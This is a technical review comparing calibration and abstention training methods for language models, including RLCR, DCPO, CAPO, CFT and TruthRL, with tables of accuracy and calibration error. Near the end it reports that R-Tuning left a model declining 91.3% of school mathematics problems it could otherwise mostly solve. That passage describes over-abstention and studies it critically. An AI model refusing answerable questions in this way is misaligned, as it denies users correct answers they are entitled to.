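|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only, stated confidence | 0.063 | 0.287 | 0.345 |
| Accuracy-only, token probabilities | 0.028 | 0.230 | 0.304 |
| CCGSPG, token probabilities | 0.021 | 0.230 | 0.304 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.357 |
| DCPO, stated confidence | 0.017 | 0.191 | 0.267 |

On AIME24, RLCR scores 0.26, which is better than the accuracy-only model's stated confidence (0.29) but worse than its token probabilities (0.23). On both AIME sets, filtering the accuracy-only model's answers by token probability would work better than switching to RLCR. DCPO has the best value on all three tests. On AIME24, its AUROC is 0.91, compared with 0.82 for RLCR, and its accuracy is also higher.

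### Code, other models and the ablation

The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is stronger outside the main mathematics experiment. On programming problems from two releases of LiveCodeBench, RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7% on one release and from 27.8% to 24.8% on the other. DCPO scored 31.4% and 28.3%, respectively. On HumanEval+, an easier set of programming problems, all three methods scored between 93% and 95%.

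RLCR also scored lower than accuracy-only training on all five mathematics tests with two other models. Average accuracy was 59.8% with RLCR and 64.3% with accuracy-only training for Qwen3-14B, and 10.6% and 14.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH-500, where sampling error is much smaller than on AIME, the Llama model scored 28.8% with RLCR and 36.3% with accuracy-only training. DCPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of accuracy-only training for both models.

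The most direct test of the proposed explanation is to remove the separation from DCPO and keep the rest of the method. Without the separation, average accuracy on the mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26, as we would expect if a calibration signal on the reasoning tokens interferes with learning to solve problems.

However, another experiment in the same paper suggests caution about a difference of 3.5 points. Ma and colleagues varied how much of the confidence target came from the group's accuracy:

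| Share of the target from the group's accuracy | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 25% | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 50% | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 75% | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 100% | 60.5% | 0.209 |

This setting changes only the reward for the confidence tokens, yet accuracy varied by 2.4 points. Either the calibration updates still affect the answers through the shared parameters, which means the separation is incomplete, or accuracy varies by a couple of points between runs for other reasons, in which case much of the ablation's effect could be noise.

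### Training the order of confidence instead of its level

The conflict in the proposition comes from lowering average confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, instead train only the ranking of responses by confidence. Their method, CAPO, measures confidence as the average log probability of a response's tokens and aims to make it higher for right responses than for wrong ones.

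They first show that GRPO, without the division by σ, already follows the gradient of a kind of ranking objective. For each pair of one right and one wrong response, this objective increases linearly with *t*, the right response's average log probability minus the wrong one's. Widening a gap that is already large therefore improves the objective as much as an equal change in *t* that corrects a pair in the wrong order, so training can keep improving the objective without improving the ranking. In their experiments, GRPO's ranking got steadily worse as its accuracy rose.

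CAPO replaces the linear objective with the loss

log(1 + e^(−*t*/τ))

where τ is a constant, 0.5 for their larger model. Pairs in the wrong order now get more weight:

| Gap between the right and the wrong response | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong response has higher confidence) | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 |

A right response's advantage is the sum of its weights against all the wrong responses in the group, and a wrong response's advantage is minus the sum of its weights against the right ones. Training therefore makes every right response more likely and every wrong one less likely, as accuracy-only training does. Confidence affects only the size of the change, so the accuracy and calibration signals move each response's probability in the same direction.

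CAPO also ignores right answers to which the original model assigns a very low probability, on the theory that they are lucky guesses. It ignores wrong answers to which the model assigns a very high probability as well, because they may contain nearly correct reasoning. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or fell.

Wang, Lou and colleagues trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math and tested them on six sets of math problems. On AIME 2025, the chance that a correct response outranked a wrong one to the same question rose from 0.63 with GRPO to 0.78 with CAPO for the smaller model, and from 0.54 to 0.79 for the larger. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better, whereas SimKO, an earlier method meant to prevent GRPO's overconfidence, lost about 12 points on AMC problems.

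CAPO's AUROC compares answers to the same question, so it is not comparable with the AUROC figures elsewhere in these experiments, which compare answers to different questions. A model's confidence could rank its answers to each question well and still not distinguish hard questions from easy ones. The researchers therefore also plotted selective accuracy against coverage, and CAPO's curve was above GRPO's for both models.

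Better ranking also helped with voting. In a vote over 16 sampled answers per problem, weighted by token probability, the larger CAPO model solved 38.3% of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems and GRPO solved 33.3%, a difference of three problems out of 60.

CAPO's confidence score is an average log probability, which a user cannot read as the probability that an answer is correct. Converting it to a calibrated probability would take a further step, such as rescaling on labelled data. The researchers did not compare CAPO with RLCR because they excluded methods that ask the model to state its confidence, reasoning that the wording of the prompt affects the result.

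### Starting with a wider range of confidence

Calibration training may also be difficult because the confidence values a model needs to learn rarely appear during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models that had not been trained for calibration and found that fewer than 5% of the models' stated confidences were below 50%. The models nearly always stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

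Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. Suppose the model chooses confidence value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, that value has an expected reward *uᵢ*, and the average reward over all values is *J*. The gradient for the score that makes the model choose value *i* is

π*ᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*)

Training barely reinforces a confidence value that the model writes once in a thousand responses, however good that value would be. If one value has 99% of the probability, the absolute gradients across all values sum to at most 0.02. In a run with RLCR, the model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The trained model was 39 points less accurate on the harder MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

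In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found the same obstacle in tasks where the answer is a single token, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". They measured confidence as the probability of that token. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, and between 95% and 99.9% of the responses gave the decision a probability above 0.99. Selecting among such responses cannot produce calibrated ones. They argue that the decision token copies a conclusion from the reasoning, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether the conclusion is right.

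Wang, Luo and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, with a method called CalibSFT. They sample 50 answers to each training question and relabel each answer with a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). On a question with a 30% success rate, a right answer gets 65% and a wrong one 15%. DCPO uses the same mixture as its target. The team then selects equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, 34,900 in total. The model learns confidence from all of these examples, but learns reasoning and answers only from those with correct answers.

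They tried five calibration methods on Qwen3-8B, starting from either the original model or the CalibSFT model. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with the original model to the result with the CalibSFT model. *Rewarding Doubt* started from a model already trained for accuracy, with CalibSFT added between the accuracy training and *Rewarding Doubt*.

| Method | Accuracy, eight mathematics tests | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, eight other tests |
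|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% |
| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 44.0% → 45.7% |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 43.7% → 45.6% |
| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 44.0% → 44.8% |
| CoCA | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 43.7% → 45.6% |
| C3RL | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 43.4% → 44.6% |

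Even without CalibSFT, the results show little sign of a conflict between accuracy and calibration. None of the five methods lost more than 0.6 points of accuracy on average in either group of tests, and four of them gained on mathematics. DCPO keeps the two rewards separate, but it was no more accurate than RLCR and had a lower AUROC. Over three training runs each, RLCR averaged 65.5% on mathematics (standard deviation 0.7 points) and DCPO averaged 64.7% (standard deviation 0.2 points).

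CalibSFT improved ranking for all five methods. The fine-tuning took only 6.9% as many GPU-hours as RLCR, although it also requires sampling about 1.8 million answers. Accuracy rose by up to 2 points, which could come from the fine-tuned models' extra practice on correct solutions or from better exploration of confidence. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it does not include accuracy-only training from the same starting point.

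One ablation is directly relevant to the claim that DCPO protects accuracy by separating tokens. When Wang, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the confidence tokens alone, its mathematics accuracy fell from 59.3% to 43.6%. When they also trained it on the correct answers, accuracy was 58.5%. Updates to the confidence tokens can therefore make the answers much less accurate. DCPO probably avoids this partly because it continues to reward correct answers.

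Yaldiz and colleagues instead change the reinforcement learning to adjust the probability of the decision token directly. They report that this keeps the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning while reducing ECE by up to 9 percentage points.

Their baseline experiments compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three sizes of Qwen3 and four datasets. GRPO was more accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by about 3 points on average, but supervised fine-tuning had the lower ECE in all 12. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the 8B model scored 83.8% with an ECE of 14.8% after GRPO, and 81.3% with an ECE of 6.0% after supervised fine-tuning. However, only the GRPO models reasoned before answering, so the difference in accuracy may come from reasoning rather than from a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

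### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep RLCR's reward and add a second stated confidence. The model reports how likely its answer is to be right, *a*, and how likely its reasoning is to be sound, *r*. The reward is RLCR's, minus a penalty:

0.4(*a* − *r*)² if the answer is right

0.15*r*² if the answer is wrong

The first penalty discourages a model from being sure of an answer while doubting the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. No one checks the reasoning during training, so both penalties depend only on the answer and the two confidence scores the model states.

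The penalties slightly distort the incentive to be honest. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states about 57% confidence in the answer and 46% in the reasoning. A deliberate error still has no advantage, because its reward is at most 0 and an honest attempt can always get at least that.

| Model, trained on mathematics | Measure | Accuracy-only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
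|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, other tasks | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, other tasks | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
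| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | ECE, mathematics | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, other tasks | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

RL-ARC was more accurate than RLCR in every case, but for Qwen2.5-7B most of its advantage on mathematics comes from a difference of two problems on AIME24. RL-ARC solved four of the 30 problems and RLCR solved two, which accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.7 points between their averages. On MATH-500, a larger test, accuracy-only training scored 64%, RLCR 57% and RL-ARC 58%, so RL-ARC recovered only about one of the seven points that RLCR lost. When Lee and Lee varied the weights of the two penalties, mathematics accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with no clear pattern.

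RL-ARC's gain in ranking is clearer for Qwen3-8B, where AUROC on mathematics was 0.83, up from 0.76 with RLCR. AURC fell from 0.20 to 0.16 on mathematics and from 0.35 to 0.34 on other tasks. A separate confidence estimator attached to the accuracy-only model matched RL-ARC's AUROC on mathematics, with slightly higher accuracy, but reached only 0.57 on other tasks, against RL-ARC's 0.69. Similarly, Damani and colleagues found that after HotpotQA training, their separate classifier lost much of its value on unfamiliar questions.

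### RLCR in other hands

Three of these papers reran RLCR as a baseline. The table shows average accuracy on tests that resemble the training data.

| Rerun by | Model and task | Accuracy-only | RLCR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics, same confidence prompt | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | −4.5 |
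| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | −3.5 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | −1.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |

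Eight of the nine comparisons show a loss, and most of the losses are larger than the 0.2 to 0.9 points that Damani and colleagues reported on mathematics and HotpotQA. All three papers propose alternatives or additions to RLCR, so their authors had less reason to tune it carefully. But Wang, Luo and colleagues also had less reason to do so, and they found no loss.

Their gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence that RLCR helps, because it comes mainly from AIME24, where RLCR scored 59.5% and accuracy-only training 52.9%. The average gain over the other seven tests is 0.4 points. Ma and colleagues, using the same model family and size, found that RLCR lost 7.2 points on AIME24.

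The effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the three teams found changes of −0.9, +1.2 and −0.6 points, which suggest little or no effect once the model has to state a confidence. The two Llama models lost more. Outside the training domain, RLCR beat accuracy-only training by 1.7 to 4.1 points in three of Lee and Lee's four comparisons, and matched it in the rerun by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

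The training recipe could also explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained RLCR only on groups that contained both right and wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same correctness reward, so RLCR's reward varies only with confidence. Because RLCR updates the whole response, it then reinforces whatever reasoning came with the lowest confidence. Excluding these groups removes the updates in which calibration alone shapes the reasoning.

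They also allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,000 for Ma and colleagues and 4,096 for Lee and Lee, which left more room for hard problems. All three reruns sampled eight answers per question, while Damani and colleagues sampled 32, so group size cannot explain why the reruns disagree with one another. Testing these explanations would require changing one setting at a time, with several training runs for both RLCR and the accuracy-only model.

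## Restoring calibration in models tuned on human preferences

Chat models usually also go through preference tuning. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people's choices between pairs of responses train a reward model, whose scores then train the language model. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the language model on the pairs directly, by minimising

log(1 + e^(−β*d*))

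where β is a constant and *d* is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response, 30% prefer the other, and the model starts out finding them equally likely. The average loss is lowest when β*d* = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With β = 0.1, that makes the preferred response about 4,800 times as likely as the other. Matching people's preferences would make it 2.3 times as likely.

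*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls this preference collapse. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They tell the model to reply with a single letter, and measure its confidence as the probability of that letter divided by the total probability of A, B, C and D.

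### The accuracy threshold

Let *a*₀ be the highest accuracy that a network can reach with an ECE of zero. Xiao and colleagues call accuracies below *a*₀ the calibratable regime, because a model there can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Accuracies above *a*₀ form the non-calibratable regime, where ECE is by definition greater than zero.

The theorems bound a quantity related to ECE, the average gap between a model's letter probabilities and those of the calibrated model at the threshold. At any accuracy *a*, some model has a gap of at most 2|*a* − *a*₀|, and every model has a gap of at least *C*|*a* − *a*₀|, where *C* is an unknown positive constant. ECE never exceeds the gap, so if the threshold is 60%, some model with 70% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.20. But the lower bound applies only to the gap, so the theorems do not establish how much calibration a model must lose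 for each point of accuracy above the threshold.

The two bounds on the gap assume that a model can represent any probability distribution over responses. Under that assumption, the non-calibratable regime is empty. Take any model, and collect the questions on which it picks A. Replace its probabilities on all of them with the actual frequencies of A, B, C and D among the correct answers, then do the same for B, C and D. The new model is perfectly calibrated and at least as accurate as the old one, so no model can be above the threshold. (This argument is not in the paper.)

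The threshold can therefore only limit what a particular network achieves with its own unadjusted letter probabilities. It does not limit stated confidence, a separate classifier or probabilities rescaled after training, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy always produces an ECE of zero. Xiao and colleagues do not determine where the threshold lies for a real network, so they infer a model's regime from how it responds to training.

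### Two ways to fine-tune

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains the preference-tuned model to predict the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues found that adding an explicit calibration term to the loss made little difference, so the version they report is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is the log score, which penalises confident errors heavily and can therefore correct overconfidence by itself.

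The regularised version (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy much further, and it does add a calibration term. Each round has two steps, following the pattern of expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models that contain unobserved quantities:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top letter.
2. Calculate the accuracy in each bin and train the model's confidence towards it.

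If the model is about 95% confident on a group of questions and gets 70% of them right, the target probability for its top answer letter becomes 70%. The other three letters share the remaining 30% and keep their order. The calibration term is the squared difference between the model's letter probabilities and these targets, multiplied by a weight λ, which is 1 in the main experiments. The convergence guarantee for expectation-maximisation does not cover this procedure, because that guarantee requires two answer choices and a different loss.

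### Accuracy and ECE before and after

The experiments used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training used 3,000 questions from MMLU (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). One test had 2,000 other questions from the same sources, and another had 2,000 school science questions from ARC-Challenge.

| Test | Model | Accuracy: before | CFT | RCFT | ECE: before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
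|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Same sources | Vicuna-7B | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Same sources | OLMo-2-7B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Same sources | Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 78.1% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
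| ARC-Challenge | Vicuna-7B | 52.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ARC-Challenge | OLMo-2-7B | 66.4% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 78.6% | 77.7% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The fine-tuned models were more accurate than the original model in every comparison, and general chat quality roughly held. When GPT-4 compared their responses with the original model's, it preferred CFT's 46% to 62% of the time and RCFT's 46% to 50% of the time.

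RCFT's gains of 17 to 23 points on the three familiar datasets are large for 3,000 training questions. They do not carry over to ARC-Challenge, where RCFT is about as accurate as CFT or slightly worse, so much of the gain may be specific to those three datasets.

Comparing RCFT with the original model also hides what the calibration term costs. Xiao and colleagues varied its weight and measured accuracy and ECE on the familiar sources:

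| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 | Calibration term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 89.6%, 0.09 | 84.1%, 0.15 | 83.4%, 0.09 | 43.7%, 0.02 | 24.8%, 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83.2%, 0.12 | 73.2%, 0.16 | 60.2%, 0.05 | 38.8%, 0.11 | 22.9%, 0.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 88.5%, 0.10 | 84.3%, 0.18 | 85.1%, 0.10 | 49.0%, 0.00 | 27.7%, 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.9%, 0.10 | 80.9%, 0.13 | 83.0%, 0.10 | 42.2%, 0.04 | 26.7%, 0.00 |

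For three of the four models, setting λ to 1 lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points and left ECE the same as without the calibration term. For Vicuna, ECE fell, but accuracy fell by 23 points. A weight of 0.4 made both accuracy and ECE worse for every model. One possible reason is that the targets come from accuracy on the training questions, which the model gradually learns to answer, so they may be too high for new questions. With the calibration term alone, the models ended up guessing at random, which is perfectly calibrated at 25% confidence.

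Xiao and colleagues read these results as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but they applied temperature scaling only to the original models. Applying it to the models trained with λ = 0 would have kept their accuracy of 83% to 91% and probably lowered their ECE. Without that comparison, the accuracy lost at λ = 1 is better evidence about this particular calibration term than about calibration in general.

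### A less favourable retest

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested CFT on the same four models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the CFT paper. When they trained and tested on similar multiple-choice questions, CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, but ECE ended up near 0.24 for every model, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 in the earlier paper. The two studies used different batch sizes, fine-tuning settings and mixtures of questions, and nobody has isolated which of these matters.

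Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, gave worse results on the multiple-choice test:

| Model | Accuracy: before | CFT | CALM | ECE: before | CFT | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 66.8% | 64.1% | 64.5% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.7% | 42.2% | 45.0% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.7% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 49.3% | 51.6% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

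Jin and colleagues propose CALM, which learns a separate temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary. It chooses these to spread out the model's predictions on held-out questions, while the network's weights continue to fit the training answers. CALM lowered ECE for all four models, but Mistral lost 8 points of accuracy. For each method, the researchers chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, so the chosen settings could lose nearly a fifth of it.

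Averaging weights is a simpler way to restore calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolate between a model's weights before and after alignment. They report that some of the interpolated models are more accurate than the model either before or after alignment, and recover much of the lost calibration.

### A calibration term inside preference tuning

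Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent the damage by adding a calibration term to DPO itself. At each token of a response, *c* is the highest probability that the model gives to any next token. An estimate *z* of whether that choice is right comes from the correct token's lead over its strongest rival, squeezed into a range from 0.27 to 0.73. The term is

*z*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *z*)*c*

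For rejected responses, 1 − *z* replaces *z*. The whole term has a weight of 0.1 next to the DPO loss.

This term is an expected absolute error, so it has the same flaw as DCPO's confidence reward. If *z* is 0.6, the term is smallest at *c* = 1, not at *c* = 0.6. On preferred responses, it pushes confidence toward 1 for any token that is more likely right than wrong. The improvement in calibration may come from the rejected responses, where the reversed target pushes confidence down. It may also come from shorter training, since CATTO ran for two epochs and the DPO baseline for six.

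The experiments used Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before choosing a label. It had to pick the best of four responses in Reward Bench 2 and the better of two summaries in TL;DR. In SNLI and ANLI, it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Accuracy: DPO | DPO then RCFT | CATTO | ECE: DPO | DPO then RCFT | CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 65.4% | 64.6% | 64.1% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
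| SNLI | 75.4% | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| ANLI | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.5% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| TL;DR | 63.9% | 63.7% | 64.3% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

CATTO was on average 0.5 points more accurate than DPO. The paper reports an average gain of 3.16 points, but that is the gain on SNLI alone. The largest loss, 1.3 points on Reward Bench 2, is two or three of its 187 test questions. These results show no sign that CATTO's calibration term reduces accuracy, but calibration is still poor, with an ECE of 0.15 to 0.26.

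Parikh and colleagues also trained on MMLU and tested on the other datasets. CATTO lowered ECE on all five and changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.9 points. However, the model trained with CATTO scored 30% on TL;DR, where guessing between the two summaries would give 50%, and 17% on Reward Bench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Because these scores are below chance, the results on those two datasets are weak evidence that CATTO preserves accuracy.

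Better evidence that the confidences became useful comes from having the model answer each question eight times and keep its most confident answer. Averaged over the five datasets, this gave CATTO 76% accuracy and DPO 66%, compared with about 70% for both when they answered only once.

Training took 70 to 78 minutes with DPO, 76 to 135 with CATTO and 1,410 to 2,909 with RCFT, all on one A100 processor. RCFT therefore took 19 to 39 times as long as DPO. But CATTO used only 500 preference pairs and fewer epochs, and each of its epochs took about three to five times as long as a DPO epoch. The totals therefore understate how much training time the calibration term adds.

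### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues restore calibration at the end of training, with supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning. This improved both average accuracy and calibration, but the change in accuracy varied by task. Accuracy rose by about 5 to 12 points on the four classification tasks, where the model trained on the datasets' own labels, and by 2 points on school mathematics. It fell from 54.2% to 52.5% on TriviaQA, and from 72.7% to 72.3% on TriviaQA with retrieved documents.

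For someone filtering TriviaQA answers, the better ranking outweighs the lost accuracy. AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and AUROC, improves from 0.147 to 0.136. But further GRPO training on the same data also gives 0.136, with an accuracy of 54.4%, so supervised fine-tuning has an advantage there only if the user needs the confidence values themselves to be accurate.

Calibrated confidence matters when a system acts on a threshold. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents only when its confidence fell below a set threshold. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The fine-tuned model's share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the possible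 gain in accuracy.

However, supervised fine-tuning does not always preserve accuracy. In Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning were less accurate than those trained with GRPO, although only the GRPO models reasoned before answering.

### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

In a multiple-choice test the model answers every question, so any fall in accuracy means fewer correct answers. These experiments therefore cannot show whether restoring calibration would make a model decline more questions when allowed to.

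Confidence is also easier to define for multiple-choice questions. The probabilities of the four answer letters can be normalized to sum to one, but an open-ended answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording is not the probability that the answer is right. Reasoning makes confidence harder to measure even with answer letters, because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes the letter. CFT's best results come from models that had to reply with a letter immediately.

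To test CFT on open-ended questions, Jin and colleagues trained models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and evaluated them on TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. The untreated models had an average calibration error of 0.085, which CFT raised to 0.133. With the best calibration weight for each model, the average was 0.111, and three of the four models were still worse calibrated than before training. CALM lowered the average error to 0.067.

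The fine-tuning by Xie and colleagues did improve calibration on TriviaQA, reducing ECE from 0.26 to 0.05. Their training data included the yes-or-no question they used to measure confidence, asked about both right and wrong answers. CFT trains the model only on the answer, so any improvement in its confidence would be a side effect.

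## Rewards for saying "I don't know" and the correct answers they give up

Several methods teach a model to abstain by rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They also trained the same models with a two-valued reward, which gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. Under GRPO, the two-valued reward produces the same advantage values as accuracy-only training.

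Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, answering incorrectly six times and abstaining twice. Under the two-valued reward, all eight responses receive −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

If one of the wrong answers had been right, the right answer would have an advantage of +2.12, each abstention +0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71. Wei and colleagues describe groups with at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, but this group would still encourage it. Abstaining has a negative advantage only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

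### How many correct answers TruthRL gives up

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with and without retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Overall accuracy: accuracy-only | Overall accuracy: TruthRL | Wrong answers: accuracy-only | Wrong answers: TruthRL | Coverage: TruthRL |
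|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 32% |

With documents, the Llama model's accuracy fell by 7.8 points and its error rate fell by 28.9 points, so it avoided almost four errors for each correct answer lost. Its selective accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. Without documents, the Qwen model gave about a third fewer correct answers and four fifths fewer wrong ones.

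We can judge how well TruthRL chooses what to withhold by comparing its accuracy on the questions it answers with two baselines. Both keep the accuracy-only model's answers to the same share of questions, but one withholds answers at random and the other withholds wrong answers first.

| Model | Random withholding | TruthRL | Perfect withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 52% | 70% | 83% |
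| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 37% | 60% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 49% | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 29% | 59% | 91% |

TruthRL is between half and two thirds of the way from random to perfect at choosing which questions to decline. A good confidence filter on the model trained only for accuracy might do as well, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested this at matched coverage (with the same share of questions answered). The published results do not show whether TruthRL's answers got worse, because they include no test in which the trained model had to answer every question.

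Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL increases accuracy, especially with retrieved documents, but their baseline is the untrained model. Even against that baseline, average accuracy rose only for Llama with documents, from 37.7% to 44.4%. It fell by 1 to 4 points in the other three cases, while accuracy-only training raised it in all four.

TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, while the accuracy-only model gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. This shows that TruthRL can avoid errors on very hard questions, but not how often it abstains when it could have answered correctly, because the test set has almost no such questions.

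### When models abstain too much

TruthRL adjusts to the model's attempts as training proceeds. R-Tuning, an earlier method, sets beforehand which questions the model should decline. Wei and colleagues tested a version that samples 256 responses to each training question, changes the target answer to "I don't know" if none is right, and then fine-tunes the model on the targets.

After this training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right before the training. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

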